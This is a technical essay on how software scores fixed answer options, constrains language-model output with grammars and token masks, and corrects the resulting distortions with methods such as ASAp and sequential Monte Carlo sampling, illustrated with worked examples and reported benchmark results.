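A model spreads its probability over every possible text, including phrasings of an answer that the program does not offer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) showed how this can make a wrong option win. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada", but it ranked "Canada" first when the rare "U.S. of A." replaced "USA" as an option. The ranking changed because most of the probability for the right answer went to wordings that were no longer on the list.

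*What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) gives a smaller example, in which the question is "Who barks?" and the options are "dog" and "cat". The model assigns a probability of 0.3 to "dog", 0.3 to "puppy" and 0.4 to "cat". "Cat" is selected because it is more probable than "dog", even though the two words for the right animal have a combined probability of 0.6.

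The remedy that Holtzman and colleagues propose is to divide by the probability of the same wording after a neutral text:

score(option) = P(option | question) / P(option | neutral text)

For one set of questions, the neutral text was just "? the answer is:". A rare wording also has a low probability after the neutral text, so dividing by that probability corrects for its rarity. By Bayes' rule, the ratio also measures how much more probable the option makes the question. In the animal example, one can therefore compare the probabilities of "Who barks?" given "dog" and given "cat", and "puppy" no longer affects the comparison.

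On the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, the three kinds of score gave these percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Raw product | Average per token | Divided by neutral probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
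| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

Division did best on most of the tests in the study, sometimes by a wide margin, but on HellaSwag it scored almost 24 points below the simple average. Its advantage may also shrink in larger models. Qian and colleagues measured how clearly each rule separates a model's scores from chance. Division did best in 66% of these comparisons for the two-billion-parameter models, but in only 17% for models of seven billion parameters or more. The researchers call the differences between model sizes suggestive because they tested only three larger models.

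Dividing by an option's prior probability assumes that this probability reflects only the option's wording. This is reasonable for "USA" and "U.S. of A.", but less so for the branches of a program. If most drafts are ready after one revision, a high prior probability for "submit" is useful information, and the division discards it. The division also requires an extra model call.

Listing the options in the prompt reduces the competition more directly, because it makes the model more likely to use the listed words. STA does this by naming both "edit" and "submit" in its header. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) still treats the competition as a problem and relies on consistent formatting to limit it.

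Many tests label the options A, B, C and D and score only the letters, which removes differences in length and wording. But the letters can introduce their own bias. In Lin's study, one version of the questionnaire used A for "not at all" and D for "nearly every day", and another reversed them. Reversing the letters changed the share of people a model flagged as possibly depressed by a median of 21 percentage points, and in one case by 85. Using digits from 0 to 3 gave a more accurate ranking of the participants than using letters in either order.

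### Prefixes and token boundaries

Some candidates begin with another candidate, and the raw product can never rank the longer one above the shorter. Suppose a model may answer with a number, "1" has probability 0.4, and "2" follows it with probability 0.75. The product for "12" is 0.30, so the raw rule picks "1". But the 0.4 includes every number that starts with 1, and the probability that the model writes "1" and stops is at most 0.10.

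The correction multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability that the text ends where the candidate ends. Lin intended to do this for questionnaire totals from 0 to 24, but the code applied the factor only to numbers that begin a longer candidate. Rescoring a sample of 25 participants with the full rule changed no screening decisions and moved the expected totals by at most 0.008 points. The published choice algorithm lacks this factor, but a programmer could supply it by adding a line break to the end of every candidate, so that no candidate is a prefix of another.

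Token boundaries can also shift where the prompt meets the candidate. *Token healing*, from Guidance, a Python library for controlling model output, shows what happens when a prompt ends in a space. GPT-2's tokeniser normally attaches a space to the word after it, so " fine" is a common token. If the prompt is "This is a ", the final space becomes a separate token and the model has to continue with "fine" without a space, which is a much rarer token. Token healing removes the last token of the prompt and lets the model generate again from there, allowing only tokens that agree with the removed text.

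The choice algorithm tokenises the candidates separately from the prompt, which makes it vulnerable to this problem. Its code also turns each token back into text before the next call, so the model may tokenise the longer text differently from the path in the tree.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) measured how a single space affects the accuracy of 15 open models on multiple-choice questions that end in "Answer:". It scored each answer letter both with the preceding space in the same token and with the space as a separate token. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, joining the space to the letter raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.5 points, which moved Qwen 2.5 72B ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct at the top of the ranking. On HellaSwag, the same change raised Qwen's accuracy by more than 11%. Lin avoided choosing between the two forms by adding the probabilities of each answer with and without the space.

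### Selecting token by token

Scoring every option in full takes time, so some systems instead build the answer one token at a time. SGLang offers a method that compares only the first token of each option and picks the most probable. Its documentation warns that this can select the wrong answer, for example when the task is to name a US president and the options are "Donald Duck" and "Millard Fillmore". "Donald" is the more probable first token, so the method selects "Donald Duck". If one option is the beginning of another, SGLang pads the shorter one with its own average log-probability before comparing them.

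*Inferring from Logits* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested several shortcuts that use only the model's first prediction. On CommonsenseQA, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B answered 70.7% of the questions correctly when it wrote out its answer, but only 32.4% when the first token of each option was scored instead. Averaging the first-position scores of all the tokens in each option helped little. For the base version of Mistral 7B, which often failed to answer in the required form, the first-token shortcut raised accuracy from 21.6% to 48.4%. The comparison is imperfect because a model that wrote out its answer could use letter labels, while the shortcuts scored only the text of the options. Still, the results suggest that the shortcut helps models that cannot yet follow instructions but lowers the accuracy of those that can.

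Guidance's `select` function constrains the model's next output to one of a given set of options. If there is only one option, it can return that option without calling the model. Such constraints usually work by masking, which sets to zero the probability of every token that no option allows and rescales the rest. In the running example, the first step rescales 0.30 and 0.50 to 0.375 and 0.625. After "ed", only "it" is allowed, so its probability becomes 1. Masked sampling would therefore produce "edit" in 62.5% of runs, even though "it" was an improbable continuation before masking.

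The running example gives a different result under almost every rule:

| Rule | "submit" | "edit" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw product | 0.30 | 0.20 | "submit" |
| Root of the product (STA and SGLang's default) | 0.30 | 0.447 | "edit" |
| Average per character | 0.82 | 0.67 | "submit" |
| Division by neutral probabilities, here 0.20 and 0.05 | 1.5 | 4 | "edit" |
| First token only | 0.30 | 0.50 | "edit" |
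| Masked sampling | 0.375 | 0.625 | "edit" in 62.5% of runs |
| Sampling in proportion to the raw products | 0.60 | 0.40 | "edit" in 40% of runs |

### Always taking the best option

If two branches score 0.51 and 0.49, the choice algorithm takes the first every time it is given the same text. STA's free-text fields vary between runs, which can change a later choice. But a branch that always scores slightly lower never runs, so a programmer who tests the program a hundred times would never see what that branch does.

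When the software samples in proportion to the scores, any branch can be chosen. If the scores are raw products that include the probability of stopping, the results have the same distribution as letting the model write freely and discarding every output other than "edit" or "submit". In the example, this gives "submit" 60% of the time. Sampling in proportion to the roots gives it only 40% of the time and does not correspond to any such procedure.

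*JET* (2026) describes the limits of rescaled percentages. Two options with probabilities of 6% and 2% become 75% and 25% after rescaling, which looks like a confident preference even though the model would write something else 92% of the time. Adding an option, or listing one twice, changes all the percentages. Lin therefore kept the total before rescaling as a measure of whether the model was following the format. An interpreter could also keep this total, and stop or ask again when it is very low.

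When the options lie on a scale, software can also average their values, weighted by probability, instead of choosing one. For each symptom, Lin compared this expected value with the most probable answer from 0 to 3.

Always choosing the highest-scoring option is deterministic only if the model's arithmetic is also deterministic. Processing the same prompts in different batches changed Lin's probabilities slightly and reversed 1 of 500 screening decisions. Running Qwen2.5 7B from a compressed file with different software changed a median of 21% of decisions. A recorded branch can therefore be hard to reproduce unless the record also identifies the model file and the software that ran it.

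### When the provider withholds the probabilities

The published code needs the full list of next-token probabilities, which Vanderbruggen and colleagues could not get through OpenAI's interface. But a list of the few most probable tokens is sometimes enough to choose between two options. If "submit" has probability 0.30 and the lowest probability on the list is 0.01, any missing token has a probability of at most 0.01, so "submit" has a higher raw product than a missing option. If both options are missing, their order is unknown.

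One substitute is logit bias, a setting that adds a fixed amount to the raw scores of chosen tokens. Microsoft's *Choices*, a documentation page for its scripting tool GenAIScript, describes using it to make listed words such as "OK" and "ERR" more probable. Adding the same amount to both words leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, so with a large enough bias the provider would sample between them almost exactly in that ratio, without revealing any probabilities. But each word should be a single token, and GenAIScript cannot compute the bias for models whose tokeniser it doesn't have.

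Repeated sampling works for options of any length. If the model picks "submit" in 30 of 100 calls, the estimate of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so ranking options with similar probabilities requires many more calls.

The usual solution is to let the model write an answer and parse it. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, ranks the options by log-probability for open models but reads the generated text for closed ones. This makes the two groups harder to compare, since the highest-scoring option may not be the one the model would write. In *Punching Above Their Weight*, models trained to generate the label of the right answer did consistently worse when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead, even though the weights were the same.

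Pipeline languages can hide this difference from the programmer. SGLang lets a program name its selection method only when SGLang runs the model itself, and uses separate code for OpenAI's models because of the limits of their interface. *Selection*, the documentation of another library, describes one `select` call that scores every option when the model runs on SGLang, but uses masked decoding when it runs on vLLM, another program for running models. It describes the SGLang version as slower but better. With the probabilities in the running example, scoring every option would always return "edit", while masked sampling would return "submit" in three runs out of eight.

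## Restricting output to a grammar

A list of options is enough for a branch with two exits, but it is impossible to list every valid number, database query or tool request. A grammar describes such a set in a few rules. Regular expressions cover flat patterns such as telephone numbers. Context-free grammars have rules that can refer to themselves, so they also cover nested formats such as JSON, which many systems use for tool requests. Constrained decoding compiles the grammar to an automaton, which determines the tokens the model may produce next.

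### The token mask

Suppose a field must hold a number from 0 up to 1, written as "0." and at least one digit. This automaton accepts such numbers:

```
S0 --"0"-->   S1
S1 --"."-->   S2
S2 --digit--> S3
S3 --digit--> S3     (accept if the text ends in S3)
```

The automaton reads characters, but the model writes tokens. Before generation starts, the software therefore tries every token in every state, one character at a time. It allows a token if the automaton can read all of it and can still reach an accepting state afterwards. A toy vocabulary of "0", "5", "25", ".", "0.", ".5", "The" and an end-of-text token gives this table:

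| State | Text so far | Allowed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | nothing | "0", "0." |
| S1 | 0 | ".", ".5" |
| S2 | 0. | "0", "5", "25" |
| S3 | 0.5 | "0", "5", "25", end of text |

Each row amounts to a token mask, a list with a one for every allowed token and a zero for every other. Generation then runs as follows:

1. The model computes a probability for every token.
2. The software looks up the mask for the automaton's current state.
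3. It sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, in practice by setting the token's logit to minus infinity before the softmax.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.
5. The sampling function draws a token.
6. The automaton moves through the characters of that token, and the loop repeats until the model produces the end-of-text token.

If the model's first-token probabilities are 0.6 for "The", 0.2 for "0", 0.1 for "0." and 0.1 for all other tokens combined, the mask leaves only "0" and "0.", and rescaling gives them 0.67 and 0.33. The end-of-text token is available only in S3, so any text that ends with it is a complete number. A length limit can still cut generation off at "0.".

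For a context-free grammar, the automaton needs a stack, and the mask depends on what the stack holds. In JSON, the token "}}" closes two objects, so it is legal only if at least two are open. Since the stack can grow to any height, the software cannot list every possible stack in a table like the one above.

### Tokens that straddle grammar symbols

Conventional parsers work in two stages. A lexer groups characters into symbols such as names, numbers and keywords, and the parser then checks the order of the symbols. A language model's tokens don't necessarily match these symbols. *GRID* (2026), which describes a system for writing database queries, gives the example of the tokens "sel" and "ect", which together spell the keyword SELECT. Forbidding such fragments would prevent the model from writing many legal queries. A single token can also contain the end of one symbol and the beginning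 of the next.

*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) illustrates the problem with a tiny language. Symbol B is an "a" followed by one or more b's, symbol C is an "a" followed by one or more c's, and a legal text alternates B, C, B, C. The mask should allow the token "aba" at the start of a text. Its first two letters form a complete B, because the second "a" cannot belong to the same symbol. That "a" could begin either a B or a C, but the grammar requires a C here, so the next character must be a "c".

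The tool GreatGramma computes in advance which sequences of symbols each token could produce from each state of the lexer. During generation, it only has to check which of these sequences the parser would accept. Earlier methods needed more than half an hour to prepare a grammar or more than a second for each token. GreatGramma took 5 to 32 milliseconds per token and prepared grammars 17.7 times faster on average than comparable tools.

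Park, Zhou and D'Antoni also found that some existing tools masked tokens they should have allowed, or never finished preparing simple grammars. According to *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), the tool SynCode lets some invalid tokens through because it saves time by looking at only the first two symbols in each token. Output is guaranteed to be valid only if the software computes the masks exactly.

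### How engines precompute masks

XGrammar, an engine that works with both SGLang and vLLM, avoids most of the checking by classifying tokens in advance. For each state of the grammar, it stores which tokens are always legal, which are never legal and which, such as "}}", depend on the context (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *XGrammar-2*). During generation, it needs to check only the context-dependent tokens, which are usually few, against the whole stack.

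Other engines store the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same prefix share a path. When the automaton rejects a prefix, *GRID* skips every token that starts with it. The method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* computes in advance exactly which stacks permit each token, so classifying the current stack once gives the whole mask.

*From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) observes that such preparation reduces overhead when the grammar is fixed or already available. Agents often need new grammars, because each request can offer different tools, each with its own argument format. Li and colleagues therefore changed the engine in three ways. XGrammar-2 builds most masks only when generation first reaches the state that needs them, and computes the slowest ones while the model is still processing the prompt. It reuses masks between grammars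 that have parts in common. It can also switch grammars in the middle of a reply. The model writes free text until it produces a tag that opens a call to, say, a weather tool. The grammar for that tool's arguments then applies until the call is complete, after which the model can write freely again. The team reports that preparing a grammar takes less than a sixth of the time earlier engines needed, with almost no delay to the output.

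In a ReAct loop, switching grammars would ensure that every completed tool request parses, while leaving the model's thoughts unrestricted. The model could still choose an unsuitable tool or give it unsuitable arguments.

### LMQL: constraints on unfinished text

A programmer may prefer to state a condition, such as "fewer than 40 words", instead of writing a grammar. LMQL, the query language that predates STA, supports this. Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2022), in *Prompting Is Programming*, define an LMQL program as a prompt with holes for the model to fill and a `where` clause with conditions on their contents. In simplified notation, one of their programs looks like this:

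```
"Pick the odd word out: {OPTIONS}"
"[REASONING]"
"[RESULT]"
where  no line break in REASONING
  and  fewer than 40 words in REASONING
```

The difficulty is that a condition describes the finished text, while the software has to pick tokens when only part of the text exists. A condition that is true now may become false later. LMQL therefore computes both the current value of every expression and a mark that describes how the value can still change:

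- `fin`: the value is final.
- `inc`: the value can only grow, like the text itself or its word count.
- `dec`: the value can only shrink.
- `var`: the value may change in any way.

After "skirt is clothing", the condition "no line break" is true but `var`, because the next token might contain a line break. Once a line break appears, the condition is false and `fin`, because generation never removes text. If one condition in a chain joined by "and" is false and `fin`, the whole chain is too, even if the other conditions are still undecided.

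LMQL computes the mask by applying the same reasoning one token ahead. For each possible next token, it works out the value and mark the `where` clause would have if the model chose that token, and it masks the tokens that would make the clause false and final. For example, if the only permitted value is "Stephen Hawking" and the model has written "Steph", the remaining text must be "en Hawking". The mask allows every token that begins this remainder, including "e" and "en", because the model could produce the remainder through several different token sequences.

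Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prove that this procedure never masks a token from which a legal text is still reachable. If T is the set of such tokens and M is the set that the mask allows, then

T ⊆ M

The theorem guarantees that LMQL excludes no legal output, but M may be larger than T. Some tokens in M may lead only to violations, particularly when a condition refers to a later hole. For example, if the first answer must be shorter than the second, LMQL cannot check this condition while the model is writing the first answer. It then has to backtrack, and if no legal token is left, it stops without a valid answer.

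### How masking changes the probabilities

Suppose that a model's first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1, and that the grammar allows only one ending. The model gives this ending a probability of 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B:

| Text | Probability without a mask | Share of the legal texts | Probability with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + legal ending | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 50% | 90% |
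| B + legal ending | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 50% | 10% |

The model assigns the two legal texts equal probability. But at the first step the mask allows both A and B, since each can still lead to a legal text, and the sampler picks A nine times in ten. At the second step only the legal ending remains, so rescaling raises its probability to 1, however low it was before.

In symbols, let p be the model's distribution and w₁ … wₙ a text. Masking draws each token from the locally masked distribution:

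masked(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) = p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) × ok(w₁ … wᵢ) / Zᵢ

Here ok is 1 if at least one legal text begins with these tokens and 0 otherwise, and Zᵢ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step i. The target distribution is the model's own distribution over whole texts, restricted to the legal ones:

target(w) = p(w) × legal(w) / Z

In this formula, legal is 1 for texts in the grammar and 0 for others, and Z is the total probability of all legal texts. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) calls the two distributions the "locally projected target" and the "true grammar-conditional target".

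Multiplying the masked probabilities along a legal text gives p(w) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ). The distortion arises because the divisor differs between texts. The divisor is 1 × 0.1 for the text that starts with A, which raises its probability from 0.09 to 0.9, and 1 × 0.9 for the other text, which raises its probability from 0.09 to only 0.1. Masking therefore favours texts that reach a point where legal continuations are improbable.

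*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that an exact sampler would multiply each token's probability by c, the probability that the unconstrained model would then complete a legal text. In the example, c is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B, so both products are 0.09 and the sampler picks A half the time. Masking in effect replaces c with 1 wherever it is above zero. Computing the true value of c is usually infeasible because it requires the probabilities of all legal continuations.

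Rejection sampling has the model generate text without constraints, then discards illegal texts. This reproduces the target distribution exactly. In the example, it would keep 18% of attempts. With a strict grammar and a long text, it might never produce a legal text.

The team demonstrated the distortion with a grammar that accepts 00000 and every five-digit binary string that starts with 1. They asked Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, for a binary string that ends in 1. About 90% of its strings did so without a grammar, but only 30% did with masking. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and after a 0 the mask allowed only 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works out the same case for a model that assigns every string the same probability. The string 00000 should then appear once in 17 samples on average, but masking produces it half the time.

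To correct this, Park, Wang and colleagues proposed ASAp, which learns c from earlier samples. It starts with c = 1 for every legal beginning, as masking does. After each sample, it subtracts the probability of the illegal continuations it found. In the A/B example, the first sample probably starts with A and shows that c is only 0.1 there. For the next draw, A has a weight of 0.09 and B has 0.10. Once B has also been sampled, the weights are equal. The team proved that the method approaches the target distribution as the number of samples grows, provided that very long texts have vanishing probability.

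They tested ASAp with Mistral-7B on 15 problems requiring short string-handling programs, 15 requiring formulas on binary numbers, and 6 sentences to parse, with 2,000 samples for each. On the string problems, the summed squared difference from the target was 1.24 with ASAp and 2.26 with masking. On the binary problems, it was 0.80 with ASAp and 1.85 with masking. ASAp did slightly worse than masking on parsing (0.16 against 0.11), but six sentences are too few for a conclusion.

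Getting closer to the target did not always produce more correct programs. On one problem where ASAp converged quickly, 1,588 of its samples were correct, compared with 12 for masking. On another, where it converged slowly, it had 69 correct samples and masking had 363. The two methods solved almost the same set of problems. On the string problems both solved, ASAp produced correct samples 73% less often than masking. ASAp is also slow, and on some problems 2,000 samples barely brought it closer to the target.

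Other methods correct the distortion by attaching weights to partial texts. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask in place and rewards good complete outputs, so the model learns to choose beginnings that lead to such outputs under the grammar. This changes the model, and the method no longer aims to match the original model's distribution.

### Dead ends and endless runs

A mask can also leave the sampler with no token to choose. Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026), in *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, study such failures by treating prompting, temperature, truncation and masking as operations that each turn one language model into another. Generation from the resulting model can end in a finite text, continue forever or reach a dead end, where every token has probability zero. The probabilities of these three outcomes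 sum to one, so generation stops with probability one exactly when the probability of continuing forever is zero.

Their example uses GPT-2, a prompt that asks for a real number from 0 up to 1, and a mask for numbers that start with "0.". Top-k sampling with k = 200 ran before the mask. After 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the only legal option among the 200 tokens that top-k had kept was to end the text, and after any other first decimal there was no legal option. Generation therefore failed with a probability of about 0.43, even though the grammar allows every number to continue or end. Applying the mask first would have avoided this, because top-k would then have chosen only from legal tokens. With greedy decoding, the same setup always returned 0.5.

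In this framework, Iturbide and colleagues call an operation language preserving if the model can still generate exactly the same finite texts, and distribution preserving if the probabilities of all outcomes also stay the same. Masking a token that leads straight to a dead end preserves the language, since no finished text can follow from that token, but it changes the distribution because the token's probability moves to the other possible next tokens.

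Removing one dead end can create another one token earlier, so the removal may have to be repeated. The team's safe generation procedure does this while sampling. When it reaches a dead end, it permanently forbids the last token, steps back and draws again. On GPT-2, the probability of failure fell towards zero over repeated runs. Stepping back changes the relative probabilities of the valid texts. Starting again from an empty text would preserve them, but would be slower.

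Endless runs are harder to notice because a length limit normally stops them. With the recommended settings for Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 (k = 20, p = 0.8 and temperature 0.7), top-k and top-p truncation usually removed the end-of-text token while the model was writing a number. When the length limit ends the text instead, the result may be only the beginning of a legal text. This may do no harm to a number, but a JSON record without its closing bracket will not parse.

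The same study measured how often well-formed numbers met the request in the prompt. When asked for a positive integer, Qwen3-4B wrote one with probability of about 0.78 and otherwise wrote a number with a decimal point. When asked for a number between −1 and 1, it wrote one with probability of about 0.5 and never wrote a negative number. The search stopped at a length of four, so the 0.5 may leave out longer numbers.

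### Diffusion models

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks, predict all of them at once, keep some of the predictions and repeat, instead of writing from left to right. Within a step, the model samples each position independently, so checking one position at a time does not guarantee valid output. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a full stop is allowed in either position, but a sampler that chooses each character separately may produce "..", which is invalid.

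Since the choice at one position does not affect the probabilities at the others within a step, software can work backwards through the automaton and compute the total probability of all legal completions from each state. This total is the quantity c that a left-to-right sampler cannot feasibly compute. Dang and Ermon use it to draw an exact sample from the legal texts at every step. The result is still not an exact sample from the model's overall distribution over legal texts, because generation takes many such steps.

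On a test of function calls with realistic user requests, the method raised the accuracy of the diffusion model Dream-7B from 63.9% to 71.5% with greedy decoding. With sampling at temperature 1, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 69.0%, mainly because most of the unconstrained outputs broke the format. Splitting the computation into halves that run in parallel reduced the extra running time from 114% to 4%. The method handles only finite automata, so it cannot enforce nesting of unlimited depth.

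### Format limits and reasoning

Since 2024, researchers have disputed whether restricting the output format makes models reason worse. A grammar that accepts only a number could have this effect, because the model must answer without writing intermediate steps to build on. A free-text field solves this problem only if it comes before the answer. Masking could also do harm by steering the model into improbable text, as in the A/B example, because the model conditions everything it writes afterward on that text.

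Where the format leaves room for reasoning, the measurements show little or no harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues let models write a short chain of reasoning before choosing an answer from a list. Dang and Ermon used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems, with a mask that applied only to the formulas and left the rest of the text free. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

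| Model and task | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B, odd word out | 33.3 | 34.5 |
| OPT-30B, odd word out | 34.5 | 34.5 |
| GPT-J 6B, dates | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| OPT-30B, dates | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| Dream-7B, GSM-Symbolic, greedy | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Dream-7B, GSM-Symbolic, sampling | 15.0 | 38.0 |
| LLaDA-8B, GSM-Symbolic, greedy | 49.6 | 49.2 |
| LLaDA-8B, GSM-Symbolic, sampling | 46.9 | 49.2 |

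The models in the LMQL tests are old and weak, and Dream and LLaDA are diffusion models, so these results provide little evidence about the strongest left-to-right models of 2026. They also do not cover formats that require an immediate answer, where harm is most plausible.

Some large accuracy gains from constraints come from better formatting. On small Sudoku puzzles, Dream-7B's greedy accuracy rose from 36.4% to 92.4% when an automaton enforced the layout and kept the given digits in place. Without the automaton, only 38% of the outputs met these requirements, and nearly all of those were correct. In Countdown, where the model must reach a target number by arithmetic, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 100% because the automaton accepted only correct equations that ended in the target.

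The clearest evidence of harm comes from the binary strings and the programming problem on which masking found 12 correct solutions and ASAp found 1,588. In both cases, masking did harm by distorting the model's probabilities, not by leaving too little room for reasoning. As with a fixed list of options, an interpreter can record the total probability of the allowed tokens, Zᵢ, to look for steps where the mask overrode the model.

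## Sampling with weighted particles

In the earlier example, the masked sampler starts 90% of texts with A, but only 50% should start with A under the target distribution. Statisticians have long had methods for drawing from a distribution that is easy to score but hard to sample directly. Applied to a language model, these methods generate several texts, score each one and use the scores to correct the proportions.

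### Rejection and importance sampling

Rejection sampling, which discards every illegal text, already gives exact samples, so the only problem is the amount of computation it needs. It takes an average of 1/Z attempts for each text it keeps, where Z is the total probability of all legal texts. In the A/B example, Z is 0.18, so it takes about 5.6 attempts. If a model must write a 20-line program and gets each line right with probability 0.8, Z is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012, and the average rises to 87 attempts. Many of these attempts go wrong in the first few lines, but the model still writes them to the end.

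Importance sampling keeps the mask and corrects for it afterwards. The software generates several texts, called particles, with the mask in place. It then gives each particle a weight, which is the probability that the model assigns to the text divided by the probability with which the masked sampler produced it:

w = p(x) / masked(x) = Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ

The software already computes each Zᵢ, the total probability of the allowed tokens at step i, when it applies the mask. To return a single text, it picks one particle at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

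In the A/B example, a text that starts with A has weight 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and one that starts with B has weight 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. Of ten particles, nine will typically start with A and one with B. The nine A particles have a total weight of 0.9, the same as the single B particle, so the software returns A or B with equal probability, as the target requires. The average weight, 1.8 / 10 = 0.18, is an estimate of Z.

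That is the typical case, but the actual counts vary. With probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, all ten particles start with A, and then no weighting can produce B. If two start with B, their total is 1.8 against 0.8, and B is too likely. Averaged over all possible counts, the probability of returning A is:

| Particles | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| 1 (the same as masking) | 90% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 10 | 62% |
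| 100 | 51% |
| Target | 50% |

Long texts need far more particles because the differences between the target and the masked distribution compound at every step. The number needed for a good estimate grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ.

### Extend, weight, resample

Importance sampling looks at the weights only when every text is complete, so it spends as much computation on hopeless beginnings as on good ones. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) uses the weights along the way. It starts with N empty particles of weight 1 and repeats three operations until all of them are complete:

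1. Extend: sample one more token for each unfinished particle, usually with a mask.
2. Weight: multiply each particle's weight by a factor for the new token.
3. Resample: draw N particles from the current set in proportion to their weights, with repetition, and give them all the same weight.

After resampling, a heavy particle probably has several copies, each of which can continue differently, and a light one has probably disappeared.

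Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, give the weight after token t as

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ × Zₜ × Φ(x₁ … xₜ) / Φ(x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The function Φ is a potential, which gives any finished or unfinished text a score of zero or more. It can express conditions that the mask leaves out. If a new line of code raises an error, Φ falls to zero and so does the particle's weight. If a text becomes less suitable, Φ might fall from 1 to 0.5, which halves the weight. The target distribution is proportional to p(x) × Φ(x), over the texts that the mask allows. When there are no extra conditions, Φ is always 1 and the formula gives the same product of Z values as before.

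In the A/B example, all ten particles still have weight 1 after the first token, because the mask allows both A and B. At the second token, the weights drop to 0.1 for particles that began with A and 0.9 for those that began with B, which are the probabilities the model gives to the legal ending in each case. SMC therefore lowers the weight of a bad beginning only at a later token. If the texts continued beyond this point, resampling would leave about five particles of each kind, each with weight 0.18.

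However, these five B particles are copies of the same text, so they can differ only in what is added after the copying. Resampling can also lose good particles by chance. Even if ten particles have equal weights, each has a 35% chance of receiving no copy in a given round. After many rounds, all the survivors may descend from a single early particle, and if that particle began badly, no alternative remains.

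Software therefore resamples only when the weights have become very unequal. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals N when all weights are the same and 1 when one particle has all the weight. For the ten particles in the example, it is 1.8² / 0.9 = 3.6. Loula and colleagues give N/3 as an example of a threshold. Here that would be about 3.3, and 3.6 is above it, so the software would continue without resampling.

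Under mild conditions, the output of SMC approaches the target distribution as the number of particles, N, grows. This guarantee does not apply to any particular small N, and most of the experiments below use between 5 and 32 particles.

### LLaMPPL: weights as program statements

A programmer could write this bookkeeping by hand for each task, but it is easy to get a weight wrong. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, built a Python library, LLaMPPL, that derives the weights from the program. The programmer writes a `step` that extends the text, and the library runs it on every particle and takes care of weighting and resampling. Three statements matter most:

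- `sample` draws a value from a distribution, such as the model's next-token probabilities after some prompt. By default it leaves the weight unchanged.
- `observe` takes a distribution and a value that is already fixed, and multiplies the weight by the probability of that value.
- `condition` takes a statement that is true or false. If it is false, the weight becomes zero.

One of the team's demonstrations was prompt intersection, in which the output has to be probable after two different prompts. A one-word program of this kind looks like this in simplified notation:

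```
step:
    word = sample(next word after "My favourite fruit is")
    observe(next word after "My favourite colour is", word)
    condition(word is not "plum")
    finish
```

Suppose that the model considers only three fruits. The first prompt determines how often each word appears among the particles, and the other two lines determine its weight:

| Word | Probability at `sample` | Factor from `observe` | Factor from `condition` | Weight | Share of total weight |
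|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.6 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 9% |
| orange | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 91% |
| plum | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Ten particles might contain six apples, three oranges and a plum. The apples have a total weight of 0.06 and the oranges 0.6, so the program returns "orange" ten times out of eleven, although the first prompt alone makes "apple" more likely. This works without instructing the model to name something that is both a fruit and a colour.

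Most of the particles in this run are wasted on "apple". To avoid this, `sample` accepts a second distribution, called a proposal, and draws from it instead. It then multiplies the particle's weight by the ratio of the original probability to the proposal's. If the proposal combines both prompts and excludes "plum", it draws "orange" 91% of the time and every particle has the same weight, 0.066. The target distribution is unchanged, but a single particle is now an exact sample from it. Proposals are rarely this good for longer texts. Lew and colleagues compared the two approaches on a prompt about favourite writers and found that the proposal that used both prompts approximated the target better.

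The library also addresses the loss of diversity by making several copies of every unfinished particle, extending them independently, and then selecting N of them without picking any twice. Particles that begin with the same text share the model's computation for it, so the total computation is close to that of beam search. However, SMC and beam search have different goals. With the prompt "The Fed says", the most probable complete text was the single word "no", even though its probability was only about 8 in a million. A wide beam search finds this text, whereas SMC returns it about as rarely as the model would write it.

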